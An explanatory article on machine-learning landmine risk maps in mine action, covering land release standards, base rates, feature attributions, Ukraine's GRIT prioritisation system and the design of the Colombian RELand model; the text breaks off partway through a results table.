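# Explaining machine-learning risk maps to the people who act on them in mine action

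## What is a landmine risk map, and which decisions does it inform?

A landmine risk map shows a statistical model's score for how likely each piece of land is to have explosive contamination. The model learns patterns from places that deminers have already investigated and applies them to places they have not. Some demining organisations and national authorities now use these scores to help decide where to send people first.

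The term "explosive ordnance" covers landmines, cluster munitions, unexploded shells, booby traps and improvised bombs. According to the UN Mine Action Service's *29th International Meeting of Mine Action National Directors and United Nations Advisers* (2026), the record of a conference held in Geneva that April, landmines and explosive remnants of war kill or injure about 4,000 people a year, most of them civilians, and some 60 countries and territories remain contaminated. Mine action, the humanitarian work of dealing with these dangers, is short of money. James Cowan, who runs the demining charity the HALO Trust, told the conference that the charity's workforce had dropped from about 11,500 to 7,500 in less than 18 months. With fewer people, mine action organisations face harder choices about which land to look at first, and a risk map can inform those choices.

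### How land goes from suspected to released

Land release is the evidence-based process that returns suspected land to use. In an affected country, a national mine action authority, normally a committee of several ministries, sets the policy for it. A national mine action centre manages daily operations, assigning tasks, monitoring the teams and usually keeping the database. Mine Action Review's *2026 results of LAP monitoring* (2026), a guide from an independent monitoring project, describes this division of labour. Accredited charities, companies and army units do the survey and clearance. They work to national standards, which each country adapts from the International Mine Action Standards (IMAS). The standard on land release is IMAS 07.11.

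The work starts at a desk, where staff review accident reports, military minefield records, earlier surveys and satellite images. Much of this material is stored in a database called the Information Management System for Mine Action (IMSMA). Colombia's holds about 38,000 landmine events from 1990 to 2022, according to *RELand* (Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a risk model for that country. Demining organisations there use this database to plan their operations. The desk work produces a list of places to visit and things to ask about. Risk models are mostly designed for this stage or the next one; *Desk-AId* (2024), for example, describes a model for assessing risk before any team deploys.

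The next step is non-technical survey, in which teams interview residents and former fighters and look at the land without entering hazardous ground. They sort what they learn into indirect and direct evidence. UNMAS's *Land Release* (2009), the edition of IMAS 07.11 that applied, with amendments, until January 2026, counts unfarmed fertile fields, villagers' accounts and minefield records of doubtful reliability as indirect evidence. Direct evidence includes visible mine parts, craters, warning signs and fencing. An accident is direct evidence if someone can establish exactly where it happened, and indirect evidence otherwise. Land with only indirect evidence becomes a suspected hazardous area, and land with direct evidence becomes a confirmed one. The surveying organisation draws the boundaries, using criteria that the national authority has agreed.

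Two of the old edition's cautions are relevant to using a model's output in this step. Fear of a place does not count as evidence unless something else supports it. A place is also not a suspected area just because teams cannot reach it or know little about it.

If non-technical survey of a recorded area finds no evidence of contamination, the land can be "cancelled", meaning removed from the record without anyone entering it. Otherwise, technical survey usually follows, in which teams enter the area with detectors, machines or trained animals to find the boundary of the contamination. They only need to find enough items to establish that boundary, and the land outside it is "reduced". Teams then clear the land inside it to a depth that the national authority sets.

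Clearance is the slow part of land release. In *Land Release Research Agenda*, written for the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), Rabie and Basto (2026) report that an ordinary metal detector can give up to 100 false alarms for each real item. Deminers often have to dig by hand to check each signal, and most of the deaths in accidents that operators reported between 1977 and 2024 happened during that digging. A good survey therefore spares teams much slow and dangerous work by keeping them off land that doesn't need clearance.

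At the end, the organisation hands over the land with its documents, and the national authority accepts it. If someone later finds a mine there, investigators go back to those documents. Under the old edition, an organisation that followed the agreed policy is in principle not liable for a missed item, and the state is responsible. The documents have to show why somebody judged the land safe, which is one reason it is awkward to include a score that nobody can explain.

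### How much evidence is enough

In mine action, "all reasonable effort" means the minimum acceptable effort to find contamination or remove the suspicion of it. A team has reached that point when more work would be unreasonable given what it is likely to achieve. This definition is vague, so each national authority has to make it concrete. UNMAS's advisory note *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021) recommends specific written criteria for cancelling and reducing land, and a minimum depth and target size for clearance, all agreed with operators and communities.

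For land where nobody found anything, the old edition supplies a useful test, which is whether one could reasonably have expected the effort to find evidence of contamination if there had been any. A short talk with two men at the roadside would probably fail this test, while interviews that also reached the women who collect firewood and the children who herd animals might pass. Some risk always remains, and the 2021 note lists overlooking such informants as one reason ordnance turns up in places nobody had suspected.

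Under the new edition of IMAS 07.11, land is released when the evidence meets criteria that the country has defined, whichever activity produced that evidence. Angela De Santis of the Fondation Suisse de Déminage, who sits on the standard's working group, singled out this change as the most important. The strength of the evidence and agreement between independent sources now matter more than the order of the steps. GICHD reported that the UN's coordination group on mine action endorsed the new edition in January 2026. It merges two earlier standards and replaces "technical" and "non-technical" with "intrusive" and "non-intrusive" interventions, though practitioners still use the older names, as do Rabie and Basto. It also recognises that remote sensing equipment can do the job of technical survey if it has gone through proper trials.

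The old edition did not insist on a fixed order either, so the change may be smaller than it sounds. But if the new wording means that the source of the evidence no longer matters, a model's score on a risk map could be part of that evidence, depending on what the score is based on.

### How a model turns records into scores

To build their Colombian risk map, Dulce Rubio and colleagues divided the land into cells of 500 by 500 metres (25 hectares). To train a model, they needed cells where they already knew whether there had been mines, so they used 15 municipalities in the department of Antioquia that had been fully demined and then declared mine-free. They labelled a cell positive if it touched a confirmed hazardous area or a cleared area where deminers had found mines, and negative otherwise.

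Several earlier models took their labels from recorded events, which is easier than using the results of finished operations. But a cell without a recorded accident may be free of mines, or it may be a place where nobody has walked yet. Using the results of finished operations avoids most of this problem.

They then attached 70 features, or model inputs, to each cell. These included distances to the nearest recorded event and to coca crops, rivers, roads and schools, along with altitude, soil texture, rainfall, population and the brightness of lights at night. For features that change over time, they used data only up to 2012, when demining began in Colombia, which helps keep the effects of demining out of the inputs.

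During training, the model, here a classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes), gives each training cell a score between 0 and 1. A formula then assigns a penalty based on the gap between the score and the cell's label. The usual formula, cross-entropy, gives a penalty of −log(*p*) for a contaminated cell with score *p* and −log(1 − *p*) for a clear one. For a contaminated cell, the penalty is about 0.1 at a score of 0.9, 2.3 at 0.1, and 4.6 at 0.01. The computer adjusts the model's internal settings slightly to reduce the total penalty, scores the cells again, and repeats this until the total stops falling by a useful amount. The model can then score cells in land that no one has surveyed.

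Such a model has to be tested under conditions that resemble its intended use. Contaminated cells cluster, so a test on randomly chosen cells would mostly involve close neighbours of the training cells and would overstate the model's accuracy. Dulce Rubio and colleagues instead held out one municipality at a time, trained the model on the others, and checked its scores in the one held out. They also tested the model in Bolívar, a different department. Even so, land often remains unsurveyed because it was too dangerous to enter, and patterns from the safer, finished municipalities may not hold there.

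A high risk score means that cells with similar features in the training areas were contaminated more often than most. Unless those features include measurements of the ground, the score holds no information about what is in the ground in this particular cell. The score also applies to the whole 25-hectare cell. A cell counts as positive even if a hazardous area overlaps only one corner, so the score doesn't show where in the cell to look.

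### Missed mines, false alarms and rarity

A model can wrongly score contaminated land low (a missed mine, or false negative) or clear land high (a false alarm, or false positive). The standard penalty is the same for a contaminated cell scored at 0.1 as for a clear cell scored at 0.9, even though a missed mine can kill someone.

The model's two kinds of error have very different consequences on the ground. A missed mine can leave people farming or walking on contaminated land. A false alarm wastes survey time, may keep a family off a good field for years, and keeps a team from working on a real minefield. Rabie and Basto describe the same trade-off for hazardous areas that surveyors draw by hand. A boundary that is too wide sends expensive teams to uncontaminated ground, and one that is too narrow leaves contamination outside it.

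Anyone using a risk map has to choose a cut-off, the score above which a cell gets a visit. A lower cut-off catches more of the contaminated cells but also sends teams to more clear ones. Any formula for setting the cut-off depends on a judgement about how many wasted visits are worth finding one minefield earlier, and the people responsible for the programme should make that judgement.

All of this is harder because positive cells are rare. They made up only 1.6% of the cells in the Antioquia data. A model that called every cell clear would be right 98.4% of the time and never find a mine, so high accuracy is almost no evidence that a model can find mines.

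Rarity also changes how to read a high score. Suppose a region has 10,000 cells with contamination at the Antioquia rate: 160 contaminated, 9,840 clear. Now suppose (these numbers are invented) that a model flags 80% of the contaminated cells and only 10% of the clear ones, which sounds pretty good. It flags 128 contaminated cells and 984 clear ones. The chance that a flagged cell is contaminated is then:

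128 / (128 + 984) ≈ 11.5%

That is about seven times the regional average, but almost nine in ten such cells are still clear. If a survey team visits ten flagged cells and finds nothing in nine of them, that is roughly what to expect from a decent model when the thing it predicts is rare. Staff who don't know this in advance may well stop trusting the map after the first month.

The remaining 8,888 cells are below the cut-off, and 32 of them, about one in 280, are contaminated. The difference between cells above and below the cut-off is useful for deciding where to go first, but the contamination rate below it is far too high for deciding where children can play.

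The choice of performance measure can hide the problem. Papers on these models often report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen contaminated cell scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one. Dulce Rubio and colleagues point out that the rarity of contamination does not affect that curve. It does affect precision, the share of flagged cells that are contaminated, which is what a survey manager will notice in practice. If the invented region had half as much contamination and the model still flagged 80% of contaminated cells and 10% of clear ones, its point on the ROC curve would stay the same, but precision would fall from 11.5% to about 6%.

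A score of 0.7 can be read as a 70% chance of contamination only if someone has checked the scores against outcomes, for instance by confirming that about 70% of the cells scoring around 0.7 proved contaminated. Without that check, readers can safely use the scores only to rank cells.

### Directing survey without releasing land

A high score is a good reason to go and ask questions, but it is less clear whether it also counts as formal evidence. The old edition of IMAS 07.11 lists analysis of other contaminated areas, of tactics and of historical sources as indirect evidence, and a risk model arguably automates that analysis. A national authority could therefore accept a high score as indirect evidence. It would need to be careful, because at the rates in the example above, most suspected areas created from scores alone would be free of mines, and removing each one would require survey work.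 Sending a team to do non-technical survey before creating a suspected area costs much less.

A risk map can be used to decide where to survey, but a low score is not enough by itself to release land as safe. Land can be released only if the effort made would have found evidence of any contamination, and predicting risk from distances, altitude and old records does not involve searching the land. The model can miss a minefield unlike anything in its training data, and nobody would know until someone was hurt.

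The 2026 edition does not obviously rule out a larger role in the future, since it emphasizes the quality of evidence. But writing the criteria is up to each country, and the methods are unsettled. In June 2026, Rabie and Basto still listed as a research question how predictive models could improve the identification of hazardous areas and their boundaries. At the Geneva conference, the Libyan Mine Action Centre raised concerns about bringing AI into national standards while staying accountable to communities.

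A risk map can do harm even when it isn't used to release land, because it affects how long people wait for a survey. If a contaminated cell gets a low score, survey teams reach it later, and people may keep using the land in the meantime. A credible local report of mines should therefore bring a survey team, however low the cell's score.

The national authority decides where and when land release happens, and it has to weigh the benefit of clearing land as well as the hazard. A priority score ranks land by that benefit and may combine hazard with population, farming and infrastructure. Ukraine's 2026 demining plan, for example, drew partly on an automated prioritisation tool called GRIT. Risk and priority scores are easy to confuse on a coloured map, but a remote hillside full of mines can have a high risk score and a low priority score. The old edition states that low impact on a community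 may justify a delay but never the release of land.

### What it means to explain a score

A surveyor who sees a dark red cell will want to know why it is red. Global importance, which is how much a feature matters to the model over all cells, may give part of the answer. In the Colombian data, distance to the nearest recorded event is a good predictor even on its own, so it probably ranks high. Global importance helps people judge whether the model as a whole makes sense, but it does not by itself explain the red cell, which may be far from any recorded event and get its score from other features.

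Feature contributions, also called attributions, are the usual tool for explaining a single cell's score. Each contribution is the part of the score that an explanation method assigns to one feature. In an invented example, a cell scores 0.120 in a region where the average is 0.016. A method might assign +0.080 to a recorded event 300 metres away, +0.034 to nearby coca crops and −0.010 to a school close by. Added to the average, these give 0.120. The contributions describe the model's arithmetic and do not show that coca causes mines or that the school makes the land safer.

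An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output, even if the output is wrong. Suppose the accident recorded in that invented cell happened in another valley, and a clerk typed the wrong coordinates. The score is then wrong, but "close to a recorded event" is still a faithful explanation of it, and a useful one, because a surveyor can look up the record and find the mistake. An experienced deminer might be more convinced by an explanation that pointed to a river crossing soldiers would plausibly have mined. But if the model didn't use rivers, that explanation would be unfaithful, and it would send the surveyor to check the river while the bad record stayed in the database.

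## What do mine-action staff need a risk map to explain?

People use a risk map to make different decisions, so they need different things explained, and some of their questions are not about the model. For example, an explanation that leads a surveyor to a mistyped accident record would not help a farmer who wants to know why the deminers are working in the next village instead of his.

### The users and their questions

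An information analyst at a mine action centre has to decide whether the model's input data are right. In Ukraine, more than 140 organisations and 1,000 users were working with the national IMSMA database by the end of 2025, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026). The Danish Refugee Council told Mine Action Review that some hazardous areas in the database look doubtful. New ones sometimes appear all at once, with outlines that follow property boundaries, as if someone had drawn them at a desk without a full survey. UNMAS reports that survey staff in Serbia had to deal with old records that used non-standard coordinate systems, and confusing one system with another can shift a minefield's recorded position by hundreds of metres. An analyst therefore needs more explanation than "close to a recorded event". They need to open the record and see who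 reported the event, when, and how its position was determined.

The leader of a survey team wants to know what to look for and whom to ask. A nearby accident is a good lead, because the team can find the family or the clinic that dealt with it. Altitude might be a decent lead if fighters used to hold the high ground. But a contribution from rainfall or lights at night gives the team nothing to investigate, even when it accurately reflects how the model works. Rabie and Basto point out that non-technical survey relies mostly on what communities know, and that this knowledge fades as people move away. In parts of Ukraine few or no witnesses remain, so team leaders there may rely more on a map. They need to know how old its data are, since new fighting can recontaminate land that was already surveyed.

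To decide whether a risk score can go into the file as evidence, a national authority needs to know which districts the model's training data came from, how its developers tested it, how much contaminated land it missed in those tests, and which version produced the score. An explanation of one cell isn't enough, because it doesn't describe the model as a whole.

Communities tend to ask why a team is clearing their neighbours' land and not theirs. Dulce Rubio and colleagues, who built the Colombian risk map, report that their partner organisations asked for interpretability, meaning a model whose reasons people can follow, because they have to justify their priorities to communities. The usual feature contributions don't quite fit this question, because they explain why a cell scores above or below the regional average, while the villagers are asking about the difference between two places.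 A direct comparison would serve them better. For example, the neighbours' cell might score 0.12 and theirs 0.03, mostly because of a 2009 accident in the neighbours' cell. This is still only part of the answer if the authority also considered a school or the number of people farming.

Donors want to know what their money will achieve. In August 2026 Ukraine's government began work on a website where funders will be able to see current needs, choose which requests to pay for and follow the projects (Ministry of Economy and Environment of Ukraine, *Government launches development of the Donor Platform*, 2026). Donors should also ask whether the land needed clearing. According to government data cited by Mine Action Review, operators in Ukraine cleared 41.4 square kilometres of land in 2025 because it might contain cluster munition remnants. They found none on 38.4 square kilometres (93%) of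 it. Some of that land may have held other ordnance, but the figure suggests that operators clear a lot of land that better survey could have ruled out.

### What GRIT does

Ukraine's government now uses one system, GRIT (Ground Rehabilitation through Innovation Technologies), to address several of these questions. GRIT mainly produces a priority score that ranks land for clearance, but it also estimates hazard in the process.

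The project began in 2023 with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. *Artificial intelligence to help demining Ukraine* (Ministry of Economy of Ukraine, 2023) promised that the system would allow timely scrutiny of demining decisions. In March 2025 the ministry approved criteria for ranking land, covering safety, socio-economic benefit, the environment and agriculture. It presented the platform in Kyiv that December.

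GRIT scores cadastral plots, the parcels in the land register, because many agencies already keep their data by plot. *How new technology is helping make Ukraine's demining process greener* (Temchenko, 2026) gives the fullest list of what GRIT combines: satellite images, non-technical survey results, craters, elevation, soil, vegetation, protected nature areas, infrastructure, farming, transport routes and population. Temchenko writes that machine learning then estimates each plot's level of risk, how complex the work would be, what pollution to expect and how accessible the land is.

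Counts of the datasets vary. *Humanitarian demining results for October* (2025), which despite its title is a Ukrainian notice about the platform's launch, gives more than 20. The National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine's *Scientist of the NAS of Ukraine Olena Pareniuk spoke about the humanitarian* (2026) gives over a hundred. The lower figure is probably a count of sources, judging by the title of dev.ua's *Over 100 datasets from 26 different sources*.

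The score depends on benefit and complexity. According to Mine Action Review, a plot ranks highest if clearing it would bring large social, economic or environmental benefits and the work would be fairly easy and safe, and lowest if the benefit would be small and the work difficult. *Presentation of the Prioritization System Concept in Humanitarian De-mining*, from hmh.news, describes an earlier outline of the formula, with coefficients for economic, social and ecological potential and a security coefficient that would be "key". Neither account gives numerical weights. At the meeting where the ministry presented the outline, Oleg Bondarenko, who chairs the parliamentary committee on environmental policy, asked for clear rules on how officials would set the coefficients, so that nobody could manipulate the results later.

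Deputy economy minister Ihor Bezkaravainyi gave two examples at the launch. In one, a suspected area of about 6 hectares blocked 137 plots totalling over 200 hectares, because the owners would not farm land that might be partly contaminated. Each hectare cleared would return more than 30 hectares to use. In the other, GRIT identified suspected land within 5 kilometres of schools where most pupils attend in person. An official could explain either result to a farmer in a minute. However, both results depend on the outlines in the database. If someone drew the 6-hectare area at a desk along property lines, the number of plots it blocks may also be wrong.

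Officials first used GRIT for the 2026 demining plan, which provides for clearing almost 9,600 hectares and for non-technical survey in 134 local communities. It is unclear how much of the plan came from GRIT. The National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine puts the figure at 5,000 hectares of farmland in six regions. In UNN's *This year Ukraine plans to demine almost 10000 more hectares*, Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko says the whole list of almost 10,000 hectares was compiled with GRIT. A ministry official told the Geneva conference that the plan had been formed partly with GRIT, which fits the smaller figure better. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine transitions to digital planning for humanitarian demining* also describes GRIT as a tool for setting priorities on agricultural land, not for demining in general.

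### What "explainable" covers

At the same conference, in April 2026, Ukraine's economy ministry and its UN partners presented GRIT in a session with the word "explainable" in its title. According to UNMAS's summary, they showed the data layers and the outcomes that planners expect from clearing a plot, such as restored farming or access to services, before anyone issues a tasking order.

An official can show which facts the system holds about a plot and what benefit clearing it should bring. This is useful, and many programmes can't do it. Rabie and Basto describe prioritisation systems in many countries as weak and too reliant on simple measures such as square metres cleared.

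The summary does not mention the weights, or any method for explaining how the machine-learning part estimated the risk. Going by this description, villagers could learn that the system records few farmers on their land, but might not learn how much that lowered their place in the queue or why the model rates the hazard there as low. Access is also limited, though operators can request it from the state's Centre for Humanitarian Demining. Some operators told Mine Action Review that important decisions in Ukrainian mine action are not always transparent, but they accept that martial law restricts what the authorities can share.

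### Explaining a hazard and explaining a priority

A survey team can check a hazard estimate on the ground and find that it is wrong, but a priority score also contains judgements about what matters most, which no survey can settle.

Here is a simplified priority score for two plots. The weights and values are invented, and the sum leaves out complexity. Each value runs from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | Weight | Plot A: value | Plot A: weight × value | Plot B: value | Plot B: weight × value |
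|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Economic benefit | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Social benefit | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Environmental benefit | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Priority score | | | 0.49 | | 0.51 |

Plot B scores slightly higher. If the ministry raises the weight on hazard to 0.5 and lowers the weight on economic benefit to 0.2, plot A scores 0.56 and plot B scores 0.44, so the order reverses with no new information about either plot.

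If the ministry publishes the weights, anyone can explain these totals with simple arithmetic. They can see that plot B ranked first because of its economic value and argue about whether that should count for so much. But the table doesn't show why plot A has a hazard value of 0.9. That number may come from a machine-learning model with dozens of features, and explaining it requires the same methods as explaining a risk map. A platform could therefore be completely open about its priorities but leave its hazard estimates unexplained, or the other way round.

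Priorities can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Logos Press' *Ukraine may face new exclusion zones due to landmines* reports that Ukraine's government used to put forests and nature parks last. After mined roads kept fire engines from reaching large forest fires, the ministry began developing a separate programme for forests. Someone who asks why a forest has moved up the list needs to hear about the fires, which a chart of feature contributions would not show.

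It isn't obvious whether a hazard should raise or lower a priority score. In GRIT, danger to residents presumably raises a plot's score through the security coefficient, while danger to deminers makes the work more complex and so lowers it. Sometimes it may be right to leave very dangerous land uncleared. *From Clearance to Outcomes*, by United Nations in Ukraine, argues that a country can exclude some contaminated land from use, or find another purpose for it, instead of clearing all of it.

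Ranking land by high benefit and low complexity also favours valuable fields with few mines, and a suspected field with no mines at all would rank even higher. Ukraine already has a related problem in a different scheme, which reimburses farmers for demining. That scheme concentrates on surface contamination on farmland and doesn't prioritise heavily contaminated areas. In January 2026 prosecutors were investigating allegations that some of the plots being demined were already being farmed. None of this shows a fault in GRIT. Removing an unfounded suspicion also helps a farmer who won't plough because of it, but survey can often do that for much less than clearance costs. A donor looking at a high priority score should be able to see the hazard estimate next to it, with the reasons for each.

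### The sceptical case

Russell Gasser, a consultant who studied failed demining technologies in the late 1990s, warns in his July 2024 editorial *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?* that a machine-learning system may leave no audit trail after a serious error, so nobody can be sure how to prevent the next one. He also thinks that anyone judging a safety-critical system should look at its training data before its hardware or software. He argues that two systems with the same hardware and software are different systems if their training data differ.

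Gasser mainly criticizes large language models, which can produce convincing but false answers, and systems that detect individual mines. He welcomes AI for planning, reports, translation and training. A risk map that helps decide where to send survey teams is closer to the planning he supports than to the detection he rejects. The model behind the map doesn't write text, so his figures on how often chatbots invent things don't apply, but a wrong score can look as convincing as a right one.

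Gasser's point about audit trails applies here, and a mine action centre can partly address it by storing the model version, inputs and score for every cell, along with the decision someone made. After an accident, staff can rerun the calculation, correct a suspicious record and see how much the score changes. This works well for errors in the data, but less well when every record is correct and the pattern the model learned doesn't hold in that district. To spot this kind of failure, people need to know where the training data came from, as Gasser also points out, and feature contributions don't show this.

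Gasser also raises liability, which risk maps complicate. Suppose a child steps on a mine in a cell with a low score, a year after a team put off its visit because of that score. Nobody had released the land, so a rule about who is responsible for items that clearance missed doesn't obviously help. The software supplier, the analyst who loaded the data and the official who chose the cut-off can each blame the others. An explanation of the score might help investigators find out what happened, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. An authority would do better to decide responsibility beforehand and put in writing who sets the cut-off, who may overrule a score, and what they have to record when they do.

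In Geneva, the Libyan Mine Action Centre raised a concern about accountability to communities. Accountability requires giving people reasons, a way to object, and an official who has to respond. If villagers say that soldiers mined a track but the map gives it a low score, explaining the score clearly does little for them unless their report can change what happens next. Libya has already had to wait for rules on new technology. The founder of Free Fields Foundation, a Libyan demining organisation, told the conference that his group first tried drones in 2016, and that questions about accreditation, training and whether a drone survey can stand alone are still open.

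Some scepticism comes from inside the technology industry. Subsphere Corporation ran a session in Geneva on marketing that hides the technical limits of AI, and argued that AI systems should inform human judgement, not replace it.

James Cowan of the HALO Trust called the new land release standard "at its heart a permission structure". He reads it as permitting people to act on evidence and to cancel land that the evidence shows doesn't need clearing. Humanity & Inclusion, another demining charity, said that the sector now has to trust the decisions its standards allow. But Fadi Alsaleh, who directs Syria's mine action centre, stressed that decisions have to stay grounded in evidence, however great the pressure to speed up.

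Cowan's argument works well against anyone who would clear every suspected field out of fear, but less well against Gasser or the Libyan centre. Permission to act on evidence supports using a risk map only if the map's scores count as evidence, and the new standard lets each country set the criteria for that.

### Can a score itself be indirect evidence?

The argument for a risk model is that it automates a kind of analysis mine action already accepts. But much of a score may come from records already in the file.

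A little arithmetic shows why this is a problem. In the earlier invented region, 160 of 10,000 cells are contaminated, and the model flags 80% of the contaminated cells and 10% of the clear ones. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of contamination by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Suppose also that villagers report mines ten times as often in contaminated cells as in clear ones. For a cell with both a flag and a report, the odds are:

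(160 / 9,840) × 8 × 10 ≈ 1.3

That is a chance of about 57%. With the report alone, the odds are about 0.16 and the chance is about 14%.

The multiplication is valid only if the flag and the report are independent, both among contaminated cells and among clear ones. If the villagers are describing the accident that gave the cell its high score, the authority has counted one event twice, and the true chance is much closer to 14% than to 57%. This mistake would be serious because the new standard puts weight on agreement between independent sources.

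Here the authority does need an explanation of the individual score. If most of the score comes from that accident, the accident belongs in the file as evidence and the score adds almost nothing. If most of it comes from terrain and access routes, the score may add something new, but it could count only as weak indirect evidence because it is inferred from other places. Even that would require the model to have performed well on land in the same country that was not in its training data.

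An authority could treat risk scores much as Ukraine treats drone and satellite images. Ukraine's national land release standard, in force since April 2025, allows drones and satellite images as part of non-technical survey, according to *Звіт щодо виконання Операційного плану заходів*, the Ministry of Economy and Environment of Ukraine's progress report on the national mine action strategy. The national database also has a layer made from satellite images that shows which fields people are farming. Planners use it to decide where to send teams for another survey, but under Ukrainian standards, farming is not enough by itself to cancel a suspected area.

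Much of this is still open in Rabie and Basto's research agenda of June 2026. Their question about predictive models is how to combine conflict history, survey records, satellite images and sensor readings. They also ask what methods, quality checks and accreditation would make remote-sensing results credible evidence for land release. That question is about drones and satellites, but a national authority would have to ask the same about a risk score.

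The research agenda's questions on locating contamination do not cover what the people who receive a model's output need explained. The agenda describes priority setting as a central challenge but leaves it out of its research questions. It also notes that authorities find it hard to approve remote-sensing tools because the sector has no commonly accepted way to test them. Among detection systems, only the metal detector has its own test protocol within the international standards. An authority that wanted to accept risk scores as evidence would probably have to design the test itself.

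## Can a landmine model be built to show its own reasons?

Developers can train whatever model predicts best and use a separate method to explain its scores, or they can design the model so that people can see directly which features it uses. Dulce Rubio and colleagues tried the second approach with RELand (Risk Estimation of Landmines), the model behind the Colombian risk map. RELand makes a good test case because they published its design, data and results in detail, and field teams have tried it.

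### How RELand selects features

RELand is a neural network that scores a cell by passing its 70 features through layers of multiplication and addition, using weights that the computer adjusts during training. In an ordinary network every feature feeds into every part of the first layer, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. Dulce Rubio and colleagues therefore put a "mask" in front of the network, which is a list of 70 non-negative weights, one per feature, that add up to 1. The network first multiplies each feature by its mask weight, so a feature with a weight of zero has no effect on the rest of the computation.

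A function called sparsemax produces these weights. The network computes a raw number for each feature. Sparsemax then subtracts the same amount from every number and replaces any negative result with zero, choosing the amount so that the remaining numbers add up to 1. Suppose the raw numbers for three features are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.7, 0.3 and −0.4, so the mask is (0.7, 0.3, 0).

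RELand modifies an earlier network, TabNet, which computes a separate mask for every case. Dulce Rubio and colleagues instead averaged the masks over all the training cells and used that average everywhere. A demining organisation therefore gets a single list of important features to discuss, but loses TabNet's case-by-case explanations.

The masked features go into "decision blocks", small groups of layers whose outputs the network adds together to get the score. The final version of RELand has two blocks. To get the second block's mask, the network multiplies the first mask by −1 and applies sparsemax again, which favours features with low weights in the first mask. In the example, (−0.7, −0.3, 0) becomes (0, 0.35, 0.65), so the feature that the first mask removed now has the largest weight.

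The global importance of feature *j* is:

importance(*j*) = Σₛ ηₛ Mₛ,ⱼ / Σᵢ Σₛ ηₛ Mₛ,ᵢ

Here Mₛ,ⱼ is the feature's weight in the mask for block *s*, and ηₛ is the total output of that block. The denominator makes the importances add up to 1. If the first block's output in the example is three times the second's, the three importances are about 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16, so even the feature that the first mask removed has an importance of 0.16.

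Something like this seems to have happened in RELand. In the published table, where the importances add up to 100, none of the 70 features is at zero, and about half have nearly the same low value, between 0.67 and 0.84. That is probably a floor created by the second mask rather than evidence that each of these features matters a little. With only one block, many features drop to zero or very close to it.

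The formula also leaves out what a block does with a feature after the mask. The block might multiply the feature by a number close to zero, or use it to raise the score in some cells and lower it in others. A feature's importance therefore measures how much of it enters the network and doesn't indicate whether it raises or lowers the score.

### Training the model to rely less on past events

Contaminated cells tend to be near recorded events, so a model can do well by predicting mines wherever there is an event nearby. But this rule misses minefields where nobody has recorded an accident, and it sends teams to places where an accident happened but no mines remain. Dulce Rubio and colleagues used invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, to weaken the model's dependence on this rule.

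They sorted the training cells into two groups, called environments. In "easy" cells the rule gives the right answer: there was an event within 500 metres and deminers found mines, or there was no event and no mines. In "hard" cells the rule gives the wrong answer. (Anyone rebuilding the model should note that the paper's experimental section states this definition with the labels reversed, apparently by mistake.)

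Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), reduces the total penalty over all cells. IRM adds a second term for each environment *e*:

Σₑ [ Lₑ + λ (dLₑ/dw)² ], evaluated at w = 1

Lₑ is the usual cross-entropy penalty in that environment, w is a number that multiplies the model's output, and λ sets how much the extra term counts. The derivative dLₑ/dw measures how the penalty would change if w increased, scaling up all the model's outputs. If it is zero, no small rescaling would reduce the penalty.

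Suppose the derivative is −0.3 in the easy cells and +0.3 in the hard ones, with both groups counting equally. Larger outputs would help in the easy cells and hurt in the hard ones by the same amount. These effects cancel, so ordinary training makes no correction. IRM squares the derivatives before adding them, which gives a penalty of λ × (0.09 + 0.09). To reduce this penalty, the model has to score cells in a way that suits both groups, which should mean giving more weight to features such as terrain and land use.

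In the original method, environments are usually different places or conditions of data collection, but here they depend on whether deminers found mines. The rule is therefore always right in one group and always wrong in the other, so a model that treated both groups strictly alike would have to ignore nearby events altogether, even though they are the best predictor available. In practice the extra term is only a penalty. IRM somewhat reduced the model's overall dependence on past events, but the number of events within 500 metres is still RELand's most important feature.

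### What users see on the map

The web interface has three layers. The first shows the recorded events, and the second shows each cell's risk score, which users can filter by municipality. The third groups cells into low-, medium- and high-risk zones using a statistic called Local Moran's I, which compares each cell's score and its neighbours' scores with the average. A cell belongs to a high-risk zone if it and its neighbours all score so far above average that the pattern would be unlikely (at the 1% level) if the scores were scattered at random.

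This test measures whether similar scores cluster together. Neighbouring cells usually have similar scores anyway, because they are at similar distances from the same roads and events. A "statistically significant" zone is therefore no more likely to contain mines than its scores suggest.

The map layers do not show why a cell received its score. A team leader can compare a red cell with the events around it but would have to look elsewhere for the list of important features. Dulce Rubio and colleagues also restricted access to the interface because someone could use the map to harm communities.

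The team later changed how it draws the zones. Dulce Rubio (2024) explains in *Identification of hazardous areas for priority landmine clearance* that high-scoring cells are often scattered and that moving teams and equipment between them is expensive. The new method picks the set of cells with the highest total reward within the budget. The total is the sum of the cells' scores plus a bonus for each pair of cells, which shrinks with the distance between them. In an invented example, two adjoining cells scoring 0.5 each might get a bonus of 0.9, for a total of 1.9. The method would choose them over two distant cells scoring 0.8 and 0.6, which total only about 1.4 because their bonus is close to zero.

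This makes sense logistically, but it complicates the explanation. A cell can now be in a priority zone partly because of its neighbours, and a villager couldn't learn that from a list of the features behind the cell's own score.

### How well RELand ranks land

For the tests that held out one Antioquia municipality at a time, the most practical measure is the average number of clear cells ranked above a contaminated one. Lower is better. Dulce Rubio and colleagues also report a precision-recall score, which is the area under a curve of precision against the share of contaminated cells found. Higher is better for this score, and a random ranking would get roughly the contamination rate, which is 1.6 out of 100 across these municipalities. The table gives averages, with standard deviations across municipalities in brackets.

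| Model | Clear cells ranked above a contaminated one | Precision-recall score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, distance to nearest event only | 227 (211) | 17 (11) |
| Neural network, distance to nearest event only | 203 (185) | 19 (11) |
| Logistic regression, all features | 258 (243) | 25 (24) |
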